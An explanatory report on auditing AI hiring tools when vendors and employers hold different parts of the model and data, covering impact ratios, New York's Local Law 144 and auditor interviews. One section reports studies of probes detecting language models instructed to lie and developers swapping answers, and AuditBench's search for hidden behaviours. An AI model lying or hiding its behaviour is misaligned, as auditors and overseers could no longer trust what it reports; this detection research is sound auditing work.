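# AI audits when different parties hold the model and the data

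## What an audit needs and who holds it

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system against criteria set beforehand, such as a law, an industry standard or the maker's own claims. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares AI audits to oversight of the American car industry, where federal agencies check vehicles against safety rules and check the fuel economy figures that manufacturers disclose.

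An audit of how an AI system affects people usually needs a way to examine the model and *deployment data*, which are records of what went into the system in real use, what came out, whom it affected and what happened to them. In hiring, a *vendor* builds the tool and sells or licenses it, and a *deployer*, the employer, uses it on applicants. So one party often controls the model while another controls the data needed to judge its effects. Under this arrangement, called *split custody*, the auditor may be unable to compel either party to hand anything over.

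A company's audit of its own product differs from an outsider's audit. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on how to design AI audits, classifies audits by who performs them. The company performs a first-party audit. A customer, or someone the customer hires, performs a second-party audit, typically to check that the product meets the contract. Ostensibly independent auditors perform a third-party audit, usually to standards set in advance.

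Papers define "external" and "third-party" auditors differently. Cen and Alur call an outside auditor "external" if the company hired it and "third-party" if the company did not, as with a regulator or a journalist. *Outsider Oversight* reserves "external" for people with no contractual ties to the company, which is closer to Cen and Alur's "third-party". It is safer to ask who chose the auditor and who pays than to rely on the label. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors of the companies building the most capable models disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. It also proposes cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between industry and audit jobs.

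An independent auditor still cannot measure bias without access to data. Neither can a vendor that tests its own tool if it does not know the race or sex of the people it scored.

### Access to the model

With *black-box* access, an auditor sends inputs to the model and sees only the outputs, as a chatbot user does. With *white-box* access, the auditor sees all of the internals, including the weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output). *Grey-box* access lies between the two and might include, for instance, the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible answer before it outputs one. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component.

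Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access. Companies might prefer to offer the training data, a description of the training procedure, or the model's architecture without its weights, but none of these fully determines the model. The same training data can produce many different models, some fairer or more accurate than others, so only tests of the finished model are evidence about that model. Black-box tests also allow a *prospective* audit, in which the auditor tries cases that have not come up yet, whereas a *retrospective* audit examines the system's past behavior. They concede that an auditor cannot learn from queries what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

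Auditing an employer's use of a hiring tool also requires information that the model doesn't contain. Querying a scoring model gives an auditor scores, but not the minimum score a particular employer required or the mix of people who applied there. Without that information, even an auditor who had the model's weights couldn't tell whether any real employer's use of the tool put anyone at a disadvantage.

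### Who holds what in hiring

Deployment data has five parts, and in hiring they tend to end up in different places:

| What the auditor needs | What it is in hiring | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Software that scores, ranks or sorts applicants | Vendor |
| Inputs | Résumés, application forms, test answers | Vendor and employer, sometimes a job platform |
| Outputs | Scores, ranks or categories | Vendor |
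| Thresholds and settings | The cut-off score, filters, choices made for each job | Employer chooses them; the vendor's system may store them |
| Group membership | Race, ethnicity and sex | Employer |
| Outcomes | Interviews, offers, hires | Employer |

Which rows an auditor needs depends on the question. Rerunning the model on past applicants requires the inputs. Finding out whom the tool screened out requires the outputs, the threshold and group membership. Without the threshold, the auditor can't tell whether a score of 70 was enough to pass. Finding out whether a screening result kept anyone from getting a job also requires outcomes, since people who pass the screen can still be rejected at interview.

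Audits are hardest when one party holds the model's outputs and another holds the records of which group each person belongs to. In 2023, auditors carrying out the first audits under New York City's hiring-tool law wrote about this problem for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In some cases the vendor stored the outputs and only the employer had demographic information, so the auditors needed data from several organisations to build a dataset they could test. Contracts, limits on data sharing and privacy concerns kept vendors from getting race and sex data.

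The employer has that data largely because of federal rules. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) issued jointly with three other federal bodies, direct employers to keep records that disclose the impact of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnic group. Employers collect this information by asking applicants. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, advises federal contractors to invite applicants to state their race, ethnicity and sex voluntarily, to store the answers separately from the applications, and to keep them out of hiring decisions. This separation protects applicants, but it also means that a tool can process an entire application file without receiving the demographic data that a bias audit needs.

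More than two parties may hold what an audit needs. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe hiring systems that combine one vendor's résumé parser, another's ranking algorithm and the employer's own filters. A parser that looks unbiased when tested alone can contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking algorithm and threshold. They also say that platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed control applicant data that audits need and have no obligation to share it, but they give no source for this, so it is better to check it in each case than to assume it.

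Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and claim that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated fully. This seems too strong. Their evidence is a literature review and a reading of three laws, and cooperating parties could give one auditor what each of them holds. The weaker claim that no party starts out with enough fits the auditors' experience and still describes a serious problem.

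The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, often holds both the model's weights and the logs of how people use it in the developer's own products. But when another business builds the model into its own service, custody is split again, because that business knows what the model's answers led to.

### Selection rates, impact ratios and a worked example

The standard measures of bias in hiring are simple fractions. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. (The EEOC guidelines apply the same term to any selection step, up to and including the hire.) The *impact ratio* compares that rate with the rate of the most selected group:

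impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Under the *four-fifths rule*, from the same guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of *adverse impact*, a substantially different selection rate that works against a race, sex or ethnic group. This is a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

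In a hypothetical case, one vendor supplies the same scoring tool to two employers, and each employer receives 100 applications from group X and 100 from group Y. Employer A sets a low cut-off score, and employer B sets a higher one.

| | X passed | Y passed | Selection rates (X, Y) | Impact ratio for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 | 54 of 100 | 0.60, 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 0.20, 0.12 | 0.60 |
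| Both together | 80 of 200 | 66 of 200 | 0.40, 0.33 | 0.825 |

Employer A's ratio is well above four-fifths, and employer B's is far below it. The pooled ratio is 66/80, or 0.825, which is above the threshold. Anyone who saw only the pooled figure would conclude that the tool was fine at both employers.

The pooled figure is so high because employer A passes far more people, and pickier employers count for less in the pool. With equal numbers of applicants everywhere, the pooled ratio is the average of the two employers' ratios, weighted by how many X applicants each one passed. Employer A passed 60 of the 80 X applicants who passed, so it gets three-quarters of the weight, and the pooled ratio is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.825.

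The same tool can be acceptable at A and not at B because they use different cut-offs, which often change the impact ratio. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with Y's average a quarter of a standard deviation below X's. A cut-off that passes 60% of X will pass about 50% of Y, for a ratio of roughly 0.84. A higher cut-off that passes only 20% of X will pass about 14% of Y, for a ratio of roughly 0.69. The model is the same in both cases, so an auditor can't use impact ratios to judge whether a tool like this is biased without knowing the cut-off.

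Employer B does have a defence, which is that with only 100 applicants in each group, chance would produce a gap of 20 against 12 fairly often. A standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.12, short of the usual 0.05. Twice as many applicants at the same rates would bring it down to about 0.03. When numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, or from places that used the procedure "in the same manner in similar circumstances". That does not obviously permit the pooling in the table, because employer A used a different cut-off, which is hard to describe as the same manner of use. More of employer B's own records would be better evidence.

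Under split custody, neither the vendor nor any employer can produce the table alone. Suppose the vendor holds the scores and cut-offs, while each employer holds its applicants' self-identification forms but not the scores or the list of who passed. The vendor knows that 32 of employer B's 200 applicants passed, but not how many of them belong to group X or group Y. Employer B knows that 100 people from each group applied, but can't tell which of them the tool passed. Neither party can therefore calculate the selection rate for either group.

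Swapping totals would not help either. If 32 applicants pass out of 100 from group X and 100 from group Y, the passes could be 16 from each group, a ratio of 1, or 32 from X and none from Y, a ratio of 0. Someone has to match the two sets of records applicant by applicant. The audit needs only four counts per employer, but getting them means joining one party's confidential scores to another party's sensitive personal data.

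An employer that does receive the pass list can compute its own ratio, but it still cannot see what a different cut-off would have done or how the tool performs elsewhere.

Even a perfect match leaves gaps in the data, because applicants do not have to state their race or sex. The auditors writing for IAPP noted that many organisations are more likely to have this information for people they interviewed than for people they rejected, so low scorers drop out of the analysis. Suppose everyone who passed at employer B had filled in the form, along with half of the rejected X applicants but only a quarter of the rejected Y applicants. The recorded pass rates would be 20 of 60 (33%) for X and 12 of 34 (35%) for Y, and Y would look like the favoured group.

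### The record-keeping rules are in doubt

The federal guidelines behind both the four-fifths rule and the employers' records may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that they are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* withdrew rules for federal contractors, including that department's copy of the guidelines, effective 26 October 2026.

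The EEOC plans to follow. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the agency projected final action to rescind the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, and listed a separate proposal to end the record-keeping duties. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. Auditors can still divide one selection rate by another without the EEOC's approval, but the records are harder to replace. If employers stop asking applicants for their race and sex, there will be no demographic data to match with the vendor's scores, even if everyone is willing to share.

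Employers have reasons to keep asking. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal statute against job discrimination, still makes them liable for selection procedures with an unjustified disparate impact. The National Law Review points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies can enforce it whatever happens to the guidelines. An employer that has discarded its records may lack the evidence to defend itself.

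## Working out which access and which data the question requires

An auditor first makes the question precise enough to list what is needed to answer it. "Is this hiring tool fair?" is too vague, but to answer "Did the tool pass women at employer B at less than four-fifths of the rate for men last year?", the auditor would need a list of last year's applicants, their sex, their scores and the cut-off. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that an evaluation must begin with the claim, because organisations running AI systems already have many logs and incident reports that may not fit the claim. For example, a measure that is good for spotting failures in one system may be unsuitable for ranking two systems.

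Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test. The auditor needs a criterion, some evidence, a rule for reaching a verdict from the evidence, a tolerance for wrong verdicts, and a set of assumptions about how the evidence came about. Writing down the assumptions shows what is missing. For example, an auditor who wants to know how often a tool passes applicants from each group has to assume something about who applies, and can only guess without data on applicants.

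Different kinds of access also support different conclusions. Around 2017, Facebook's News Feed ranking algorithm weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an early audit of the training procedure might have led Facebook to reconsider the weighting. But an auditor couldn't have learned from the training procedure alone how much misinformation users were seeing.

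### The parity gap has two holders

A common measure of bias is the *demographic parity gap*, the difference between two groups' average results:

parity gap = |E[f(x) | A=1] − E[f(x) | A=0]|

Here x is an applicant's file, f(x) is the tool's result for that file (1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection), and A is the applicant's group. E means an average, so E[f(x) | A=1] is group 1's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool passes. The parity gap subtracts one group's selection rate from the other's, and the impact ratio divides one by the other. Similar gaps can come with different ratios. In the earlier example, the gaps at employers A and B are 0.06 and 0.08, but the impact ratios are 0.90 and 0.60.

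Each average is a sum over all possible files:

E[f(x) | A=a] = Σ f(x) × P(x | A=a)

The vendor holds f. The employer holds P(x | A=a), the share of group a's applicants with each kind of file, because only the employer can match files to groups. If the employer also sets the cut-off, the vendor holds only part of f.

Suppose a tool passes everyone with at least three years of unbroken employment. At one employer, half of the applicants in each group meet that condition, so the gap in pass rates is zero. At another, 60% of one group and 30% of the other meet it, so the gap is 0.30. The tool's code and weights are the same at both employers, so an auditor can't determine the gap from them alone. An auditor with only the applicants' files and group memberships couldn't calculate it either, without knowing the tool's criterion.

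Cen and Alur reach a similar conclusion about New York City's hiring-tool law. They argue that the auditor mainly needs the distribution of applicants. An auditor who has it may not need more than black-box access, because the law is about outcomes and the measures are simple rates.

Auditors can make up applicants, but they may leave out details that change the result. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested general-purpose language models as résumé screeners. Interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups once the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, although earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction to avoid bias was enough to remove it. Those details come from the employer, so a vendor's test in a neutral setting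 could miss the bias.

The local population also affects how large a disparity has to be before it counts as evidence. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, simulated cities where outcomes clustered by area for legitimate reasons. They set thresholds meant to wrongly flag 5% of fair systems. A threshold borrowed from another population wrongly flagged up to 21.0%. Thresholds based on the audited population wrongly flagged between 3.4% and 6.2%, but the share of unfair systems that the audit caught fell from 27.4% to 22.4%. Their measure compares similar individuals rather than group averages, so these error rates don't apply to the four-fifths rule. The result is still a reason to distrust any fixed threshold that nobody has checked against the population being audited.

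### Four questions, and what defeats each

| Question | Needed from the model's holder | Needed from the deployer | What usually defeats the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact: does the tool pass one group less often? | Outputs for real applicants | Applicants' files and groups, and the cut-off | No deployment data |
| Dangerous capability: could the model help someone build a weapon? | Queries to the model without its safeguards, and enough time | Little or nothing | Access only to the public product |
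| Concealed behaviour: does the model lie or hide what it does? | Many queries, and sometimes the internals | Little, unless the behaviour appears only in real use | Too little access to the model |
| Harm in use: has the system hurt anyone? | Records of versions and changes | Outcomes, and the number of people affected | No record of outcomes |

A disparate impact audit of past decisions sometimes doesn't require access to the model. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the Dutch tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits in 2021. The institute couldn't query the model and had no data on the inputs, only tables counting the algorithm's right and wrong decisions for each group. Its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

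The reverse is true for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can write their own test tasks, and records of ordinary use reveal little about how a model could help with requests nobody has made yet. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator with only the commercial product is testing the model and its safeguards together. A refusal may come from a filter even if the model has the knowledge. Limits on the number of queries can also leave the evaluator with too few results to draw a reliable conclusion. But if the question is whether a customer could get dangerous help today, the product with its safeguards on is the right thing to test.

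Evidence is mixed on whether looking inside a model helps auditors find concealed behaviour, which seems to be the clearest case for doing so. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI agent various auditing tools and measured how often it identified behaviours hidden in test models. Tools that read the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one set of models but made almost no difference on another. The best tools that only queried the model did better than any that read its internals. An auditor who is refused the weights can therefore still do useful work if the developer allows enough queries.

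Harm in use depends most on what happens after the model gives its answer. In medicine, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), the developer tracks whether the system's behaviour drifts, while the organisation that adopted it watches for safety problems in practice. Data silos between organisations may limit this monitoring. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) divides its interview questions in the same way, with questions for developers about how they measure the model's performance in real settings and questions for deployers about how they determine who benefits and who is harmed.

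An auditor assessing harm also needs to know how much people used the system, because ten injuries in a thousand uses are far more worrying than ten in a million. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* notes that often only the system's developer or operator has this information, so the evaluator with the best access may not be the most independent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists privacy and the lack of infrastructure for sharing findings among the obstacles to learning from usage data.

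### Trading access for queries and computing power

An auditor who can't get everything on the list may be able to substitute something else for what is missing. Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how well such substitutions work in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They simulated three kinds of audit and, in each, trained a small neural network, called a *probe*, to do the auditor's job.

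Goyal and colleagues varied the probe's access to the model, the number of queries, and the probe's size in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and ran each combination 64 times. The lowest level of access was the model's answer alone. The next added the raw score or probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added *hidden layers*, the intermediate calculations between input and output, starting with those nearest the output.

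| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the parity gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a swapped answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect a lie | 4 language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | about 1,200 to 30,000 |

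Goyal and colleagues trained some classifiers with a penalty on the parity gap and others with a reward for it, to get gaps of many sizes. They scored each probe by its error, the average distance between its estimate and the true gap. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

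This is expected, because the parity gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and black-box access already reveals the outputs. The main limit is sample size, which access to the model's internals doesn't increase. If about half of each group passes, estimating the gap by counting passes among 50 people per group gives a standard error of about 0.10, which is larger than the gap at either employer A or employer B.

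Access mattered much more for detecting a swapped answer, where a dishonest developer responds to a query with the model's answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by *AUROC*, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

With predictions alone, the probes scored about 0.50 regardless of their size or the number of queries, because a "pass" looks the same whichever file produced it. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first hidden layer 0.05, and the middle layer almost nothing. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data helped little.

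These scores depend on how carefully the developer cheats. In the main experiment, the model had to give the substitute input the opposite answer with similar confidence. When the substitute was just the nearest input with the opposite answer, the model was usually close to undecided about it, and the raw score alone was enough to detect the swap almost every time.

For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts of a language model instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. In one transcript, the user asked whether Bishkek was the name of a city. A false answer counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and normally answered that question correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

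With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.90 when they used the text and a summary of the probabilities that the model assigned to its words, and about 0.86 when they used the text alone. With one hidden layer, the average was 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Further layers added 0.01 or less each. On average, then, probes with one hidden layer did better than probes with none that had thirty times as much data. This varied by model, and for Mistral more data could make up for missing hidden layers.

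The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, a model lied by changing its answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question from the one it gave under neutral conditions, and the probes for Llama and Mistral scored close to chance. When the probe could see hidden layers, training on more transcripts often made it slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. Poor performance on new kinds of lie is a serious weakness in a real audit, because the auditor may have no examples of the deception that matters most.

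### Queries are not deployment data

In these experiments, "data" means queries to the model. For the parity gap, the auditor drew queries from a pool of 10,000 synthetic people, all labelled by group. Goyal and colleagues calculated the true gap from another 10,000 people in the same population. The simulated auditor therefore already had the half of the formula's inputs that an employer would normally hold.

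The experiments show that a developer might offer more queries in place of access to hidden layers, but an auditor can't learn who applied to employer B by querying the model, however many queries are allowed. Goyal and colleagues mention deployment logs as something future studies could vary. Their finding that data matters more than access in fairness audits is about sample size, and doesn't show how much an auditor loses when data on the real applicant population is unavailable.

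Zaccour and colleagues tested part of that loss. They simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending among people on parole in Georgia and the other predicting public health insurance coverage in New York, and gave the auditor progressively worse data:

- **Small samples:** when the true parity gap was 0.07 to the disadvantage of Black people, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people pointed to a disadvantage for white people instead. With 500 people, 25% did.
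- **Missing inputs:** when the auditor queried the insurance model without two or three of its less important inputs, the estimates became unreliable. Where the true disparity was large, missing inputs made it look smaller.
- **Synthetic records:** artificial data that imitated the real records hid disparities. One method, PrivBayes, suggested that the groups were equal whatever the truth was.

Group totals with random noise added for privacy mostly gave the right answer, unless the noise was very heavy or the sample was small. An auditor who only needs selection rates may therefore do better with slightly noisy totals from real applicants than with detailed records of thousands of artificial ones.

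Zaccour and colleagues also tested the opposite case, in which the auditor has the data but not the model or its outputs. The auditor can train a replica on part of the data and audit that. This worked in the simulations, but it required a larger sample, complete records, and knowledge of the type of model and its training settings. An uncooperative vendor is unlikely to provide that knowledge.

In all of these tests, the auditor still had data on people from the right population, including their groups and true outcomes. An auditor who has to use data on another employer's applicants could do worse, and a larger sample from the wrong population wouldn't help.

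### Who loses when evidence is missing

Cen and Alur point out that the effect of missing evidence depends on what the auditor presumes. If the auditor presumes that a system complies until the evidence shows otherwise, the company has little reason to provide more data than it must. In the earlier example, the difference between employer B's pass rates would be statistically significant with 200 applicants in each group but not with 100. An employer with 200 in each group could therefore keep the presumption of compliance by handing over only a representative half of its records.

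If the auditor instead presumes a violation until the evidence rules one out, withholding records no longer helps the employer, because a smaller sample makes compliance harder to prove.

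## Gathering the data for New York's hiring-tool audits

New York City's law on hiring tools has no pass mark, so the question of what to presume doesn't arise. *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an *automated employment decision tool* unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer doesn't have to stop using the tool after a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing the law in July 2023.

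### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The department's rules narrow this definition, so that a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people. A computer must also have determined at least some of the inputs and their weights, so a formula that someone wrote by hand is exempt.

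An auditor can't tell from the software alone whether the law covers an employer's use of it. If an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, the interview 35% and experience 25%, the law applies. If another employer buys the same tool but gives the score 30% and the interview 40%, the law doesn't apply. Only the employer knows these weights, and it is usually the first to judge whether it needs an audit.

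### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, such as Black women or Asian men. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses a *scoring rate* instead of the selection rate. This is the share of a group that scores above the sample's median score. The employer must publish the rates, the ratios, the number of applicants in each group, the source of the data, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown.

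The auditor can calculate the scoring rate without knowing the employer's cut-off, but the cut-off can determine how much harm the tool does. In the earlier bell-curve example, with equal numbers in each group, about 55% of X and 45% of Y would score above the median, for a ratio of 0.82. The published ratio would still be 0.82 if an employer's cut-off passed only 20% of X, although the ratio of actual pass rates would then be about 0.69.

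Some tools fit neither formula. Auditors from the firm BNH.AI, writing for IAPP, give the example of a tool that sorts applicants into several categories without revealing a score. The auditor could keep the categories, merge them into pass and fail, or convert them into scores. The right choice depends on what the employer does with the categories, which only the employer knows.

### Which data the rules allow

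Section 5-302 of the rules makes *historical data* the default. This is data collected while an employer or employment agency used the tool on real candidates. Anything else is *test data*. The options depend on how long the employer has used the tool:

| Employer's situation | Its own historical data alone | Historical data from several employers | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | None exists | Allowed | Allowed |
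| Has used it, but has too little data | Not enough | Allowed if it contributes its own | Allowed |
| Has used it and has enough data | Allowed | Allowed if it contributes its own | Not allowed |

The rules illustrate the middle row with an agency that has used a tool for six months, and the last row with an employer that has used one for three years.

An employer that relies on pooled data has to contribute its own records, but the rules set no minimum share, and the BNH.AI auditors concluded that almost any percentage would seem to be enough. Suppose employer B from the earlier example, whose own impact ratio was 0.60, joins a pool with nine employers that all have employer A's results. B supplies a tenth of the applicants, and the pooled ratio is 498/560, or 0.89. B can rely on that figure even if it has enough data for its own audit. The employers in the pool don't need to have used the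 tool for the same type of job.

Pooling employers' data has a legitimate purpose, because a small employer may never have enough applicants of its own for a reliable result. A pooled audit is reasonable evidence of how the tool performs across a vendor's customers, but much weaker evidence of how it performs for any one of them.

The rules are also vague about how much data is enough. They allow test data when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", but significance normally describes a difference between groups, not an audit. If a tool passes two groups at exactly the same rate, no amount of data will produce a significant difference. A more sensible reading is that the audit needs enough data to detect a gap that matters, but someone then has to decide how large that gap is. Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't specify a statistical model,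 and the department's guidance leaves the judgement to the auditor.

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary explains why and still gives the group's size and rate. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that this can omit the people most vulnerable to bias. The threshold is also a poor guide to reliability because it is a share of the data, not a number of people. In a dataset of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could exclude a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a reliable estimate. One of the city's examples has 168 applicants and includes groups of four, which are just above the threshold. One person's score can move the rate for a group that small by 25 percentage points.

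The rules set no period or region for the data, and the department asks only that the audit explain any such limits. But the same paper goes too far in claiming that companies could audit their tools with any dataset, from any place or period, since an employer with enough historical data can't use test data. The paper recommends using only the last 12 months of data, from hiring relevant to New York. That would make audits more comparable and current, but it would also shrink the samples and push more employers towards pooled or test data.

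Auditors also have to decide how to count repeat applicants. The BNH.AI auditors describe candidates who applied for dozens of jobs at one organisation and went through the same tool each time. Counting every application gives those candidates extra influence on the result, but removing some by hand could look like cherry-picking.

### The law puts no duty on the vendor

The employer must have the tool audited, publish the results and notify candidates. Under the department's guidance, the vendor is not responsible for a bias audit of its tool, although it may commission one or coordinate data collection. The law bars auditors with a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but gives an independent auditor no right to demand data from either.

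Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, attribute this arrangement mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since vendors are unlikely to be based there. They add that employment law generally focuses on decisions that employers make, such as hiring and firing.

In both of the city's worked examples, the data is already in one place. In one, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives the auditor selection results by race and sex that it has collected from several employers. In the other, the employer supplies the scores for each group. Neither example covers the situation the BNH.AI auditors encountered, in which the vendor stored the outputs and only the employer had the demographic data.

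The rules also don't address a vendor's refusal to share data. They allow test data when too little historical data is "available", but don't specify whether data held by an uncooperative vendor counts as available. If it doesn't, an employer with years of real results could use test data instead because its vendor refused. Even then, as Cen and Alur note, creating test data requires at least the ability to query the tool, so the auditor still depends on someone who controls access to it.

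### What auditors told researchers

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners by video between July 2023 and January 2024, during the first months the law was enforced. They sent 42 invitations to people they found through published audits, their own contacts and recommendations from interviewees. The questions covered the auditors' organisations, their relations with clients and vendors, their methods, and lessons for policymakers. Four researchers developed a list of 16 themes from the transcripts, and two of the researchers coded each interview against it.

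Eleven of the 17 participants worked for organisations that provided audits. The others included people who prepared companies for audits, a consultant who had worked for a talent assessment platform, and someone from an employment platform. This is a good sample for learning what kinds of problem auditors had, but not for estimating how common each problem was. It includes little from vendors and nothing directly from employers. Some of the researchers belonged to civil society organisations that had commented on the draft rules.

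Groves and colleagues report that auditors had significant difficulty getting data because vendors worried about releasing proprietary systems or sensitive information. An auditor at a company that sells governance and compliance software called vendor cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles to clients complying with the NYC law", described the vendor as the only adversary in the process, and recalled having to be fairly aggressive to get the data. Two interviewees also said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had kept them from getting necessary data. They appear to have worked at the same data science firm, so their accounts are evidence that such agreements can block an audit, but not that they often do.

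As a compromise with vendors, auditors often used a database or programming interface that gave them controlled access to a limited set of relevant records. This access may be enough for a bias audit under the city's rules.

Employers caused difficulties too. One auditor found some clients "frugal" with their data until the first results indicated a problem, when they gave full access. This can bias audits even if nobody lies, because clients have a reason to supply more data after a bad first result, in the hope of a better one, but no reason to check whether a good first result was luck.

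Another auditor said the city's guidance had almost nothing on how to sample data, so anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave excellent results. The auditor said they would never do this, but readers of the published summary would have trouble telling whether someone else had.

### Why a vendor might refuse

The BNH.AI auditors suggest that vendors may hold back because they have a conflict of interest, fear liability, or lack the willingness or resources to take part.

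Trade secrecy is a strong reason to withhold a model's weights or source code, but a weaker reason to refuse to match scores with applicants' race and sex, because the employer has often seen the scores already. A large set of inputs and scores could help a competitor imitate the tool, but an auditor does not need the inputs to calculate impact ratios.

Vendors' concern about liability is harder to dismiss, because helping with an audit may produce public evidence against their own product. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees noted that audit reports could support civil lawsuits or regulatory action against an employer or vendor. The vendor can't control the employer's cut-off or the mix of people who apply, yet a poor ratio at one employer could damage the tool's reputation everywhere. Since the city's law doesn't require vendors to help, a cautious lawyer could reasonably advise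 against it, though other laws and contracts can change that advice.

Privacy matters most in pooled audits. An employer can usually decide to share its own applicants' results, but a pool also includes applicants to other companies, and the vendor's contracts with those companies may not allow it to share their applicants' data for an audit. A vendor that refuses to hand over a pooled dataset may be honoring those contracts, but they are not a good reason to withhold the requesting employer's own records.

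A vendor's costs depend on how many customers ask for audit data. A vendor with 300 customers in New York could receive 300 requests a year, each from a different auditor who wants a different format. Commissioning a single pooled audit is cheaper, and the vendor can show it to potential buyers. Groves and colleagues found five published audits from vendors or developers that weren't legally required to have one. Vendors therefore don't oppose audits in general, but a vendor that commissions its own has more control over which data goes into it.

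Vendors also sought more control while the city was writing the rules. Groves and colleagues analysed 46 public comments from January 2023, including seven from system developers and three from employment platforms. Vendors and platforms generally considered the law too broad and burdensome. One platform proposed letting an internal team do the audit instead of an independent auditor.

### Missing race and sex records

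Even a cooperative vendor can't supply demographic data that nobody collected. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees described clients who had not asked applicants about ethnicity or gender "because it's sensitive", and who then argued that their tools couldn't be biased. But a tool can pass one group less often without receiving applicants' race or sex, as in the earlier example of a tool that required unbroken employment.

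The department's guidance refers employers without demographic data to the rule that allows test data when historical data is insufficient. An employer with three years of scores and good demographic records has to use its historical data in the audit, while one with the same scores but no demographic records may not have to. This gives employers a reason not to ask applicants for demographic information.

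Records are more often incomplete than missing entirely. The gaps tend to be among rejected applicants, who are then left out of the audit. The BNH.AI auditors attribute this partly to timing, because an employer that asks for the information late in the hiring process never reaches many of the people the tool rejected.

Suppose that the employer has records for everyone who passed and for a share r of those who were rejected. If the true selection rate is p, the auditor will calculate:

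recorded rate = p ÷ (p + r × (1 − p))

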